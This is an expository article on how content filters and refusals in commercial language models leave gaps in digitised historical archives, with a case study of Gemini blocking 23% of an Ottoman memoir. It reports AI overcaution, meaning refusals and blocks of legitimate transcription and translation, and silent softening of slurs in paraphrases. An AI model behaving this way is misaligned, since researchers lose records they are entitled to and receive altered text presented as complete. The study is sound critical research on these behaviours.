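# Content filters on commercial language models and the gaps they leave in digitised historical archives

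## How historical texts come to pass through commercial language models

AI companies run content filters alongside their language models. These filters are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. They score both what a customer sends and what the model returns for signs of harm, such as hate speech or sexual material, and can block either. Historians, libraries and archives now run into these filters because they use the same commercial models to transcribe, correct, translate and label old newspapers, letters, court files and memoirs. A passage that describes a massacre or quotes a racial insult may set off the filter, or the model itself may decline to process it. Either way, the passage can accidentally drop out of the text that researchers later search and count.

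### From page image to data

When a library photographs a newspaper page from 1890, it gets an image that a person can read, but a search engine can't find names in it. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts that image into machine-readable text. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (Greif, Griesshaber and Greif, 2025) describes the conventional route as a chain of separate stages. First, the image is cropped and straightened. Software then works out the layout, which on a newspaper means finding the columns and their reading order, before it recognises the characters. Because it gets some of them wrong, the text is then corrected by hand, by dictionary rules or with another trained model.

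Researchers who want a table rather than running text add a step that extracts names, places or occupations. Others need a translation, and cataloguers attach subject headings and summaries. The result goes into a dataset or a search index. Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, built most of this process for half a million segments of Swiss newspapers from 1762 to 2001. They cut each issue into articles, ran OCR, had a language model correct the output and indexed the corrected text, so that readers could search it with questions in ordinary language. Searches of an archive like this cover only the text, so they will not find a paragraph that is missing from it, even if the scan is intact.

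Language models can now do almost all of these jobs. A multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, can read the page directly and handle layout and character recognition at once. A text-only model can still repair the OCR text that many libraries produced years ago with weaker software. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, point out that most institutions cannot afford to process millions of pages again, so they have to correct the text they already have. For labelling, Chavez Moutran, Murphy and colleagues, in *Assessing Large Language Models*, tried seven models on an American architectural magazine of 1882–1932, asking each for subject headings, summaries and lists of names as well as transcriptions. For translation, Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, reports on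 anecdotal evidence that scholars of the Ottoman Empire already use language models on their sources.

### Why archives turn to them

The change has been greatest for handwriting. Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, a historian's newsletter post from 2026, gives results for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, on about 10,000 words of English-language records from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The model got 1.67% of characters and 4.42% of words wrong. Transkribus, a platform that specialises in historical documents, got around 20% of words wrong unless users had first trained it on the collection.

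The gap is similar for print. Levchenko's *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* reports that the best commercial model got 3.36% of characters wrong on eighteenth-century Russian books, while three conventional systems got between 21.55% and 45.96% wrong. But a small model that Levchenko trained on 575 hand-corrected pages of the same kind got only 1.83% wrong. Part of the commercial models' advantage, then, is that they save people the work of preparing those pages. They also make many errors on difficult material. In *METATR* (2026), a multilingual test of text recognition, Gemini 3 Pro came first but still got 28.5% of characters wrong on handwritten documents.

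The other attraction is price. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (Dahl, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports processing charges of about €0.03 a page for extracting the entries in two old directories of American physicians with commercial OCR and a Gemini model. Manual transcription, in which two people typed every record independently and a third reconciled them, had cost €14.70 a page. The comparison leaves out engineering and review time, so the true gap is smaller. A rule-based script, written with the help of coding agents, also recovered more of the manually transcribed records than the Gemini workflow did, about 97% against 94%. Still, a price of cents per page is a strong reason for an institution with a large backlog to use a language model. A staff member writing in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Comparing AI Models for Document Transcription* describes hundreds of thousands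 of pages without transcriptions and a budget that has shrunk almost every year for a decade.

The tools are also becoming easier to access. FromThePage (2025), a transcription platform for libraries and archives, announced support for Gemini 3 four days after Google released the model. At the University of Virginia, according to UVA Library's *Gamechanger*, staff spent part of the winter of 2026 comparing four language models on a set of handwritten letterbooks. These trials and product launches do not show what share of digitisation work now runs through commercial models. Some of it certainly does not, as most entrants in the competition that Ehrmann and colleagues ran used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, outside any company's filter.

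### Thousands of requests, few readers

A hosted model is a language model that runs on a company's servers. Customers use it under the company's content rules, through a programming interface (API) that lets one program send requests to another. A researcher writes a short script that takes a page image from a folder, sends it to the company with an instruction such as "transcribe this page", saves the reply and takes the next image. The company usually charges by the token, a fragment of a word, and decides how long a model stays available. On 1 June 2026, Google discontinued the version that Dahl and colleagues used, so nobody can now rerun their workflow with the original model.

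A collection has to go through this interface in pieces. Greif and colleagues sent one page image per request and joined the replies into a single text file for each directory, so a page that came back empty leaves no visible gap unless the script marks it. Tekgürler sent an Ottoman prisoner's memoir to Gemini one sentence at a time. The size of the pieces matters because a filter generally accepts or rejects a request as a whole. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports an extreme case with modern text. Each request contained 1,024 encyclopedia abstracts, about 126,000 tokens, and failed if a single paragraph was unacceptable. The error message did not identify the paragraph. Sending smaller pieces limits how much text is lost when a request is blocked, but it also removes context that might have shown what kind of document the text came from.

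This produces far more answers than anyone can read. The digital portal of the cantonal and university library in Lausanne holds more than 7.5 million scanned pages, as Konstantinidis and colleagues note. At one request per page, reading each reply for one minute would take 125,000 hours, or about sixty years of full-time work. Scholarly editing is slower. American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026) reports that at least two people go over every manuscript at least four times when editing the letters of the US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore. The editor would let Gemini produce a first draft but keep all the later readings.

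No large digitisation project can work like that without giving up the saving that made it possible. FromThePage's *Is That Transcription Really Human?* (2025) observes that institutions running big transcription projects have staff who can automate sending all their documents to AI engines, and automation is the sensible choice at that scale. These institutions can still do spot checks or more targeted ones. Generative History compared transcriptions from three models and had a person check only the words on which they differed, about 4% of the text. This caught 76% of the remaining errors. The method works well for finding misread words, but it can't check a passage that a filter has blocked, because there is no transcription to compare.

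### Block, refusal, softening

A provider block happens when the company's content filter stops a request or an answer. If it stops the request, the passage never reaches the language model. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) records a safety test in which the question "How do I hunt down a human?", sent to an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service, produced an HTTP 400 error, a standard web code for a request that the server will not process. The error came with a note that the prompt had triggered the content management policy. In a digitisation project, the script receives such an error instead of a transcription.

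In a model refusal, the filter lets the passage through, but the language model declines the task in words, typically with an apology and a reason. Unlike a filter block, this registers as a successful reply, so the script may save the refusal as the text of the page unless the programmer has included a check for apologies.

The reasons models give for refusing requests are often unreliable. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT models refused to repeat Wikipedia text, citing its length, although they complied with many longer requests. Some refusals probably have nothing to do with offensive content. Greif and colleagues chose an August 2024 version of GPT-4o because later versions occasionally refused to transcribe some images, even though their sources were harmless city directories. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*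 (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to attempt a transcription of medieval English legal manuscripts and that Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for two cases. The handwriting is the more likely cause there. An empty answer is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show that a content rule was applied.

A language model can tone down a passage's offensive or explicit wording without saying so, which is harder to catch than a refusal because the answer looks complete. For *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 70,041 paraphrases of sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions. It refused outright only 232 times. Linguists rated a sample without knowing which sentences were originals, and by their ratings most of the derogatory ones had become merely informal or even polite. However, these were modern sentences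 from the web, the model dates from 2024, and a request for a paraphrase invites more rewording than a request for a transcription. The experiment shows a tendency that archives have reason to test for, but it doesn't provide a rate they could apply to their own transcripts.

More innocent silent changes are well documented in historical work. Levchenko found models replacing eighteenth-century Russian letters with modern ones. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a study of machine readings of ancient Greek editions, warns that plausible but unsupported substitutions can enter search indexes and corpora as if they were faithful transcriptions. These changes have a different cause from softening, but a later user can't detect either without going back to the image.

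### Why companies filter

Companies sell the same access to everyone, so a provider asked to translate a violent threat cannot easily know whether the customer is a court interpreter, a historian or the person who means to send it. Some customers do want help with harassment or violence, and some try to produce sexual material involving children, which is a serious crime in most countries. Google's published list of harmful content for its Gemini models, as Tekgürler summarises it, covers child sexual abuse and exploitation, personal information that could expose someone to harm, hate speech, dangerous or malicious content, harassment, sexually explicit material and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus.

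Besides using filters, companies train the models themselves to avoid harmful output, and refusals and softening come largely from that training. OpenAI reported toxic output rates of 6.48% for GPT-3.5 and 0.73% for GPT-4 on a standard test, figures that Ferrara and colleagues cite.

Concern for reputation also encourages strict filtering. One shocking answer can lead to a newspaper story or a lawsuit, whereas wrongly blocking a paragraph from 1890 does the company almost no harm, especially if the customer never notices. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons to accept a fair number of wrongly blocked passages, and the customers affected are a small group with unusual material.

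### Ordinary content in old records

Historical texts are unusual partly because violence, sex and abuse are a large part of what people in the past had reason to write down. Court records are the clearest example. As Tekgürler remarks, testimony about an assault can be expected to contain language that a filter would flag as harmful, and the proceedings depend on an accurate rendering of it. English judges before 1828 commonly wanted proof of ejaculation as well as penetration in a rape trial, so the questions to witnesses and their answers were explicit. Church courts that heard defamation cases recorded the insult word for word, since the words were the offence.

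War memoirs describe the killing and captivity their authors lived through. Newspapers reported murders, inquests, executions and lynchings alongside grain prices, and American papers during slavery carried advertisements that identified escaped people by their scars and brands. Colonial files used words that are now slurs as administrative terms. British officials registered indentured labourers as "coolies" and sorted children into schools and institutions as "half-castes". Historians who want to trace those labourers or children have to search for the terms the clerks used.

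## Where and how a passage is blocked

Suppose a library sends a hosted model a page from an 1830s assault trial and asks for a transcription. The request can fail in three places: the input filter, which scores what the library sent; the language model itself; or the output filter, which scores the answer. All three run on the company's servers, and the library receives only the result. Depending on the company and the point of failure, that may be an error, an empty reply, an apology or a transcription that breaks off halfway down the page.

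### The path of a request

The input filter checks the whole request, including both the instruction and the page image or text. It scores the request for each kind of harm that the company wants to catch and blocks it if any score reaches a set threshold. On Microsoft's Azure service, the script then receives an HTTP 400 error with the code "content_filter", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Google's long-standing interface for its Gemini models instead returns a reply without an answer. A field in that reply gives the reason for the block, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

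If the request gets through, the model generates its answer one token at a time. There is no separate harm score at this point, and the customer has no threshold to adjust. A refusal is the text that training has made most likely for that request. Companies train models to decline both tasks they shouldn't do and tasks they can't do, such as reading an illegible image, and the two kinds of refusal can look similar. OpenAI gives refusals their own content type, so a script can identify them without searching for words like "sorry".

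Switching off a content filter doesn't change how the model itself behaves. Yoshioka (2025) described on a Microsoft forum disabling the filters on an OpenAI model and still getting the answer "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." A moderator replied that the refusal probably came from the model itself.

The output filter scores the complete or partial answer. When Google's filter blocks an answer, it deletes the text, sets the "finish reason" to SAFETY and passes nothing back to the model, so the model cannot try again. Microsoft's Azure returns a blocked answer with HTTP 200, the web code for success, and only the finish reason shows that the filter intervened. If the filter blocks the same testimony in the prompt, Azure returns an error, so a script that counts only errors will catch blocked prompts but miss blocked answers.

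Some programs stream answers, receiving text while the model is still generating it. Microsoft then releases the text in segments until the filter detects something above the threshold. The program may save the top half of a page and lose the rest, starting at or near the passage that triggered the filter. Microsoft warns that a long answer can occasionally come back incomplete even without streaming. An archive is more likely to overlook a half-missing page than an empty one, because the file contains text.

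When a model transcribes a page, the input and output filters score roughly the same words. The input is a picture of handwriting and the output is clean typed text, which is probably easier to classify, so a violent passage may well pass the input filter and be blocked by the output filter. When the model labels a page and only has to return a subject heading such as "assault trials", the output contains very little that a filter would block. An article could therefore be missing from a transcription and still have a heading in the catalogue. These expectations are based on the design of the filters and would need testing on real collections.

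If Microsoft's filter is offline or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the reply includes a note that the filter did not run. A page may therefore come back complete one day and blocked the next, even if nobody has changed a setting.

### Google's scores and thresholds

Customers can adjust Gemini's filters for four harm categories. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide to its enterprise platform, defines hate speech as negative or harmful comments about someone's identity or protected attributes, and harassment as threatening, bullying or abusive comments about another individual. Sexually explicit content includes any reference to sexual acts. Dangerous content promotes or enables harmful goods, services and activities. Violence has no category of its own, so a description of a battle or a murder has to score under one of these four.

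For each category, Google computes a probability score, which estimates how likely the text is to belong to the category, and a severity score, which estimates how bad the harm would be. Both run from 0 to 1, and Google sorts them into four levels: negligible, low, medium and high. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence might get a higher probability score, even though many readers would think the second describes something worse. The guide's other example, which is closer to archival work, is a historical discussion that mentions violence, which can have a low probability and a high severity.

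Google's services use the probability and severity scores differently. The developer service blocks on probability alone, while the enterprise platform, by default, blocks when either score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is medium and a passage scores low for probability but high for severity, then by Google's stated rules the developer service would return it and the enterprise platform would block it. Two libraries could therefore use the same model with what looks like the same setting and end up with different gaps.

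The levels are a little opaque. In Google's sample outputs, a severity score of 0.22 counts as medium for harassment, but 0.28 counts as low for hate speech, so the cut-offs seem to vary. The harassment samples come from a request for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, with an instruction to be as mean as possible. At the strictest setting, the filter blocked the answers as harassment, with probability scores of 0.72 in one sample and 0.46 in another. Google chose this request to demonstrate a block, so the samples don't measure the filter's accuracy, but they do show that a filter can classify a text as harassment even when it has no victim.

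A customer can set each category to block from low upwards, from medium upwards, only at high, or never. Google has two settings for "never". Under BLOCK_NONE, the filter still computes the scores and returns them with the answer, so an archive could see how close each passage came to being blocked, while OFF returns no scores. On the enterprise platform, Google restricts BLOCK_NONE to some users.

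Both guides give OFF as the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google justifies this by saying that the models' "inherent safety" is enough for most uses. The default in 2024 is harder to establish. The enterprise guide's instructions for raw web requests still mark "medium and above" as the default, probably a remnant of the settings for older models. If so, a historian who used Gemini's default settings had all four filters running in 2024 but would have none of them running today. The default may also have differed between Google's services and model versions that year. Either way, block rates from 2024 need retesting before anyone applies them to current models. Google does not update the adjustable filters for a model it has already released, so a project can identify which filter it used if it records its model version and settings.

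Customers cannot turn off some protections. Google always blocks child sexual abuse material (code PROHIBITED_CONTENT) and answers that could expose sensitive personal information, such as national identity numbers (code SPII). It also lists built-in protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. The rule on child sexual abuse material probably matters most for archives, because old court files contain testimony about sexual assaults on children and the guides mention no exception for historical records. Only a test could show how often such testimony triggers the block.

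Google's newer interface, the Interactions API, reports blocks more explicitly than the older one. A blocked input or answer returns an HTTP 400 error with a code such as "safety" or "prohibited_content". A library that moves its scripts from the older interface may therefore count more errors, although the filters block as much as before.

### Microsoft's severity levels

Microsoft's filters for OpenAI models cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They grade each text as safe, low, medium or high in severity and, by default, block medium and high in both requests and answers. *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, a Microsoft guide whose wording dates from about 2024, gives the same default, so Microsoft has kept its filters on while Google has switched its own off. Checks for attempts to trick the model and for copied text were optional in that guide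 but are now part of the default.

Microsoft also publishes definitions of the severity levels, and several of them describe ordinary archival material.

| Content in Microsoft's definitions | Category and level | Result at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Slur in a direct quotation in research, dictionaries or media | Hate, low | Passes |
| Personal experience of violence, without violent intent | Violence, low | Passes |
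| Historical reference to genocide, without endorsement | Violence, medium | Blocked |
| Reference to forced labour or domestic servitude | Violence, high | Blocked |
| Detailed description of rape or violent sexual abuse | Sexual, high | Blocked |

Read literally, these rules would block a good part of a collection of Holocaust testimonies or plantation papers. But the definitions also class violent terms as "safe" in contexts such as history and education, and the filter is a trained neural network that may not follow its written definitions closely. The table is a reason to test a collection before processing it, but it can't predict how many pages the filter will block.

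The definitions are an even weaker guide to how the filters treat texts in languages outside their training. Microsoft trained and tested these filters in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says that quality may vary in other languages, which would include Latin, Russian and Ottoman Turkish.

Any customer can set the threshold to low, medium or high, separately for requests and answers, so an archive can choose to block only high-severity text without Microsoft's approval. For OpenAI's models, customers do need approval to switch the filters off or to use "annotate only", a setting that returns the severity labels without blocking anything. Microsoft says customers apply for this through a form. Around 2024, it accepted applications for full control only from what it called managed customers, and it was not admitting new ones, so a historian with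 an ordinary account could not get the filters switched off.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own interfaces

A customer can also buy the same OpenAI models directly from OpenAI, where the checks are different. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a classifier that sorts requests by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If this continues, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The company currently names risky biological and chemical activity as grounds for action, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds cybersecurity. By these criteria, a museum with files on wartime poison gas has more reason to worry than one with murder trials, and it could lose access to the model rather than just single pages.

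A block can look arbitrary. In *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted a GPT-5 error with the code "invalid_prompt". The only explanation given was that the prompt might violate the usage policy.

OpenAI offers an optional service that scores text for violence, hate and sexual content. A customer can request these moderation scores along with an answer, and OpenAI notes that the model still generates the answer normally. The violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or injury, and OpenAI's sample, a frame from a war film, scores above 0.8. Azure blocks a page by default if its severity level for violence is high. With OpenAI's service, a high score only labels the page, and an archive could use that label to find its difficult pages. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model that produces the scores, so scores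 from different years may not be comparable.

Anthropic's current Claude models have classifiers that can decline requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and "general_harms" for everything else in the usage policy. A blocked passage about a lynching or a rape would presumably fall under general_harms. Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. It does not charge for such refusals under general_harms, which suggests that more requests are wrongly blocked in this category, although Anthropic gives no rate.

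Whichever category applies, the script receives HTTP 200 with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based on error rates will not detect this. A refused request also counts as "succeeded" in a batch, where a customer submits many requests together and collects the results later. A library could send 10,000 pages overnight and find them all marked "succeeded" in the morning, even though some have no text.

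Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when the model itself declines. The guide to streaming refusals says these answers arrive as ordinary text, while a billing guide says they arrive with the same "refusal" stop reason as a classifier block, so a script has to check for both. Customers can also have Anthropic's service automatically pass a refused request to another Claude model. The reply includes the name of the model that answered, which is worth saving because a single collection may then contain transcriptions by two models that transcribe differently.

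The table below shows what a script gets from each service.

| Service | Filter blocks the request | Filter blocks the answer | Model declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, older interface | Reply with a block reason and no answer | Empty text, finish reason SAFETY | Ordinary text |
| Gemini, Interactions API | HTTP 400 with a code such as "safety" | HTTP 400, code "safety" | Ordinary text |
| OpenAI models on Azure | HTTP 400, code "content_filter" | HTTP 200, finish reason "content_filter" | Usually ordinary text |
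| OpenAI directly | Error, for example "invalid_prompt" | Incomplete response, reason "content_filter" | Content labelled "refusal" |
| Claude | HTTP 200, stop reason "refusal" | The same, sometimes after partial text | Ordinary text or stop reason "refusal" |

### Stops for copied text

One of Gemini's reason codes, RECITATION, concerns copying rather than harm. Google designs Gemini to rarely reproduce existing texts at length, and a separate citation filter can stop an answer that seems to do so. This makes sense for an essay, but the filter can also stop a transcription, which is supposed to reproduce an existing text.

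In *Unlocking the Archives*, Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024) tested models on handwritten English documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro-001 stopped with this code on nearly every document they tried from well-known collections at McGill University, the Harvard University Archives and the William Clements Library in Michigan. They concluded that Google had trained the model on the images, the published transcriptions or both. Error rates on these familiar documents were also suspiciously low compared with those on unfamiliar ones, which gave the conclusion some independent support.

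For a fair test, the team put together fifty pages that, as far as they knew, had never been online. The pages were mostly about the North American fur trade and dated from 1761 to 1827. The next version of the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro-002, still stopped on one of them about once in thirty tries. It cited a website about early settlers as the source. The team searched the site and found none of the test pages, but it did have other notarial records from Montreal with the same opening formula about notaries residing in the city.

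Legal and administrative records are full of other set formulas that may cause the same kind of false alarm. The stop was intermittent even though the team had set the model to vary its output as little as possible, so when a page fails once and then succeeds, the cause is not necessarily a network fault.

Both models are now old, and current ones may stop for recitation more or less often. But Google still lists the code, and other companies have comparable checks. Microsoft's default settings include a filter for known text such as song lyrics and articles, and Anthropic's interface can return a 400 error after a copyright check. These filters tend to affect different documents from the harm filters. They are most likely to stop famous documents that someone has already transcribed, and a library can often recover those from an existing edition.

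### Telling a block from other failures

An empty page may also mean that the model couldn't read the handwriting. In December 2025, *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* tested GPT-5.1 on the medieval legal records mentioned earlier, and the model refused to attempt the longer cases. Asked for only the first few lines, it produced a transcription unrelated to the manuscript. The model evidently couldn't transcribe the records, so its refusals were better answers than the false transcription. A content filter probably doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal, because that model's filters narrowly targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*.

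Gemini 3 Pro returned blank answers for two of the twenty cases, transcribed nine with word error rates between 20% and 94%, and invented lines of text in the other nine. One of the two blanks was for a page about a dispute over debt and book theft, which seems unlikely to trigger a harm filter. The two pages were also not the hardest to read, since the researchers' own small model misread only 9% and 12% of the words in them, compared with its average of about 18%.

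In the same study, the researchers also gave Gemini typed drafts of all twenty cases, without the images, and asked it to correct the mistakes. It corrected the two cases that had come back blank, cutting their error rates to 4% and 8%. Since the text of both cases went into the model and came out again without a block, the blanks were probably caused by trouble reading the images or some technical fault, rather than by the content. The paper does not give the reason codes for the two blanks, which could have narrowed down the cause further. MAX_TOKENS would have meant that the answer hit its length limit. OTHER is vaguer, and Google notes in connection with it that Gemini does not support every language.

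Network and capacity problems are usually easier to recognise. If the connection times out, no reply arrives. The standard web code is 429 if a customer sends requests too fast, and 500 or above for a fault on the company's side. Anthropic reports rate limits, overloads and server errors separately from refusals. Code 400 can mean either a content block or a badly formed request, so the script has to save the accompanying message. Resending the request can also help identify the problem, because an overloaded server normally recovers, whereas Anthropic says that a refused request sent again to the same Claude model is usually refused again.

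Tools for historians don't always record why a request failed. Transcription Pearl, the program that Humphries and colleagues built for their tests, treats errors, timeouts and odd replies alike, resending the request until it gets a valid answer or has tried three times. This is a sensible way to process a large batch of pages, but a page that fails all three times is left without a transcription. Unless someone has kept the replies, users can't tell whether the cause was a recitation stop, a harm block or a bad connection.

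## A measured case: an Ottoman prisoner's memoir

Few people have counted how much of a historical text a content filter removes. Tekgürler, who works in history and computing at Stanford University, did so for the memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman soldier who spent years as a captive in Austria. Tekgürler asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the book into English one sentence at a time. After two attempts, 23% of the sentences still had no translation.

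### The memoir

The Habsburg army captured Osman in 1688, when he was a young cavalryman from Timișoara, in what is now Romania. According to Casale, who translated the memoir into English, Osman worked as a stable boy and then as a servant to aristocrats in Vienna before escaping to Ottoman territory. He finished the memoir in May 1724. Casale calls it the first book-length autobiography in Turkish and values it especially for its frank accounts of women's private lives, about which detailed sources from the period are very rare.

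The book describes fighting, beatings, love affairs and a rape, but it isn't lurid. Tekgürler notes that it contains no pornography and no calls for violence. Osman does use "infidel" and other terms that would be inappropriate today.

The language is a bigger obstacle for a machine. Ottoman Turkish was the official language of the empire until 1923. Its writers used an Arabic-based script and many Arabic and Persian words, and native speakers of modern Turkish can't readily understand it even when it is transcribed into Latin letters. English translations are scarce, which limits what history students can read, so Tekgürler tested whether machines could produce usable first drafts and came across the blocked sentences during that work.

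Only one manuscript copy survives, but scholars have published a German translation (1954), a transcription in Latin letters (2020) and Casale's English version (2021). Tekgürler scanned all three, ran OCR and used alignment software to match the Ottoman and German sentences with their English counterparts. The software merges two sentences when they correspond to one in the other language, and drops those it can't match. This left 755 Ottoman sentences and 1,699 German ones to translate.

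### Two attempts

Tekgürler adapted the script from one of Google's example notebooks, which began with a translation from French into English, so Google was demonstrating this use to its customers. The script sent each sentence separately and saved the answer with the filter's scores.

In the first pass, 208 of the 755 Ottoman sentences (27.5%) came back untranslated. Language models sometimes fail for no apparent reason, so Tekgürler sent those 208 again. This produced 34 more translations and left 174 sentences (23%) untranslated. In the German version, 363 of 1,699 sentences (21%) were untranslated after the first pass and 328 (19%) after a retry. One of the 328 had come back empty without any flag from the filter, so the analysis covers 327. Tekgürler also reports that the retry produced translations of 36 German sentences, which would leave 327 rather than 328, but this one-sentence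 slip doesn't affect the results.

About one in six of the failed Ottoman sentences and one in ten of the German ones succeeded on the retry, so most blocks persisted. But because Tekgürler retried only the failures, the study can't show how many of the successful sentences would have failed on another run. The 174 sentences are those that failed twice, and a fresh attempt would probably have produced a slightly different list.

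The paper's abstract says the filters flagged between 14% and 23% of the manuscript, but the body derives only the higher figure. The lower one probably comes from a pilot, Tekgürler's Stanford course project *Semantics of Empire*, in which Gemini 1.0 left 86 of 628 sentences from the memoir (13.7%) untranslated. A 2024 conference abstract with the same main title mentions 14% to 20% in different passages, although its table already lists the 174 blocked sentences, which make up 23% of 755. The 23% is the better figure to cite, as long as the citation explains that it is the share still blocked after a retry.

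### Filters on and filters off

The pilot also gives the clearest evidence that the filter caused the gaps. Tekgürler ran three Ottoman texts through Gemini with the standard settings, then again with the adjustable filters off.

| Text | Sentences | Untranslated, filters on | Untranslated, filters off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, 1875 | 2,693 | 176 (6.5%) | 5 |
| Chronicle of a war with Russia, 1781 | 424 | 41 (9.7%) | 1 |
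| Osman Agha's memoir, 1724 | 628 | 86 (13.7%) | 3 |

Turning off Gemini's filters reduced the number of gaps from 303 to 9, so the filters caused most of the gaps, rather than an inability to read Ottoman Turkish.

The usual measure of translation quality did not reveal this loss. Researchers often grade machine translations by their BLEU score, which measures how many words and phrases they share with a human translation, on a scale up to 100. On the memoir, Gemini scored 7.85 with the filters on and 7.84 with them off. The scores were so close because Tekgürler left the empty translations out of the calculation. That is a reasonable way to judge the sentences that were translated, but a library that chose its settings by BLEU score would see almost no difference between a nearly complete translation and one missing a seventh of its sentences.

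The same problem could affect the choice of model. Gemini 1.5 left out almost a quarter of the memoir's sentences, but it had the best BLEU score of the models in the 2024 conference abstract, 9.28 against 7.97 for GPT-4. A library choosing by translation quality would therefore have picked Gemini 1.5.

### German as a control

In the pilot, the filter blocked the largest share of sentences in the memoir of war and captivity and the smallest share in the novel, as one would expect if it were reacting to violence. But Tekgürler, who had read all three texts, judged the novel closest to modern Turkish and the memoir furthest from it, so the block rate also rose with distance from modern Turkish. The pilot therefore can't rule out that the filter was flagging text it couldn't interpret.

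The German translation helps separate the two explanations because it has the same content in a language with plenty of training data. If the rarity of Ottoman Turkish had caused the blocks, the filters should have let through almost all of the German version, but they blocked 19% of its sentences. Tekgürler concludes that the memoir's contents were responsible, and the control is convincing on this central point.

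The remaining difference between 23% and 19% is much harder to interpret, because the Ottoman sentences are longer. Before alignment, the memoir had 1,095 sentences in Ottoman and 2,101 in German, so the average Ottoman sentence covers about twice as much of the story and is more likely to contain something that the filter blocks. If one of ten short sentences describes a beating and the filter blocks it, 10% of the sentences are lost. If the same passage is written as five longer sentences, the loss is 20%.

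Sentence length alone could therefore produce a higher block rate in Ottoman, so the figures do not show that the filter was stricter with Ottoman than with German. It may even have been more lenient. The figures also do not show how much of the book disappeared, because the blocked 23% of sentences could contain more or less than 23% of the words, and the alignment software had already dropped some sentences before any reached Gemini.

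### What the filter objected to

Gemini can flag a sentence in several of its four harm categories at once, and Tekgürler counts each combination separately. These totals are sums of those combinations, so a sentence with two flags appears twice.

| Category | Ottoman, of 174 blocked | Ottoman, only flag | German, of 327 blocked | German, only flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 130 (75%) | 46 | 184 (56%) | 69 |
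| Hate speech | 58 (33%) | 0 | 74 (23%) | 7 |
| Sexually explicit | 50 (29%) | 36 | 138 (42%) | 110 |
| Dangerous content | 41 (24%) | 6 | 79 (24%) | 19 |

Tekgürler describes the two distributions as broadly similar and takes this as further evidence that the book's contents caused the blocks. The totals only partly support that description. Harassment is the most common flag in both languages, and the share for dangerous content is almost identical. But harassment appears in three quarters of the Ottoman blocks and just over half of the German ones, while sexual content is much more common in German. Among sentences with a single flag, the most common category is harassment in Ottoman and sexual content in German.

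These differences are probably too large to be due to chance. If every sentence were independent, a gap as wide as the one for harassment would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. That calculation overstates the certainty, because a violent episode usually runs over several sentences and so they aren't independent, but the two patterns still seem different.

The longer Ottoman sentences explain part of the difference. They have more room for several kinds of content, and 49% of the blocked ones had more than one flag, compared with 37% in German. This would raise the Ottoman shares for harassment and hate speech, but it should also raise the share for sexual content, which is lower than in German. That share is lower even among all the sentences sent, where the filter flagged 6.6% of the Ottoman ones as sexually explicit and 8.1% of the German ones.

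There are several possible reasons. The filter may recognise sexual language better in German, the translators of 1954 may have chosen more explicit words, or the alignment software may have kept more of the love affairs in the German version. Both versions are aligned to the same English translation, so a researcher could compare individual passages to check whether the filter blocked the same events in both languages, which would help to decide between these explanations. The evidence so far suggests that the memoir's contents caused most of the blocks, but that the language influenced which contents the filter caught.

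The category names also need caution. No Ottoman sentence had a hate speech flag without a harassment flag, so the filter barely distinguished the two. In July 2024, Google's developer guide also defined harassment in the same words that its enterprise guide now uses for hate speech. And since Gemini has no category for violence, the 130 harassment flags don't mean that Osman's memoir contains 130 sentences of harassment in the everyday sense.

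Among the blocked sentences, the filter's estimates of severity and probability rose together, with a correlation of 0.91 in Ottoman and 0.94 in German, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its probability estimates were higher for harassment than for dangerous content. It also gave the German sentences somewhat lower severity scores than the Ottoman ones in three of the four categories, but the difference was not statistically significant.

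### Where the gaps fall in the story

Tekgürler divided the text into stretches of 25 sentences and plotted the flags in each to see where the blocks occurred. Sentences flagged for hate speech, dangerous content and harassment together were more common near the beginning, where Osman is captured, and near the end, where he flees across Austria in disguise. The chapter titles of the English edition, *Prisoner of the infidels*, follow the same course, from "Surrender", "Ransom" and "Crime and Punishment" to "To the Border". However, only ten of the blocked Ottoman sentences had that exact combination of flags.

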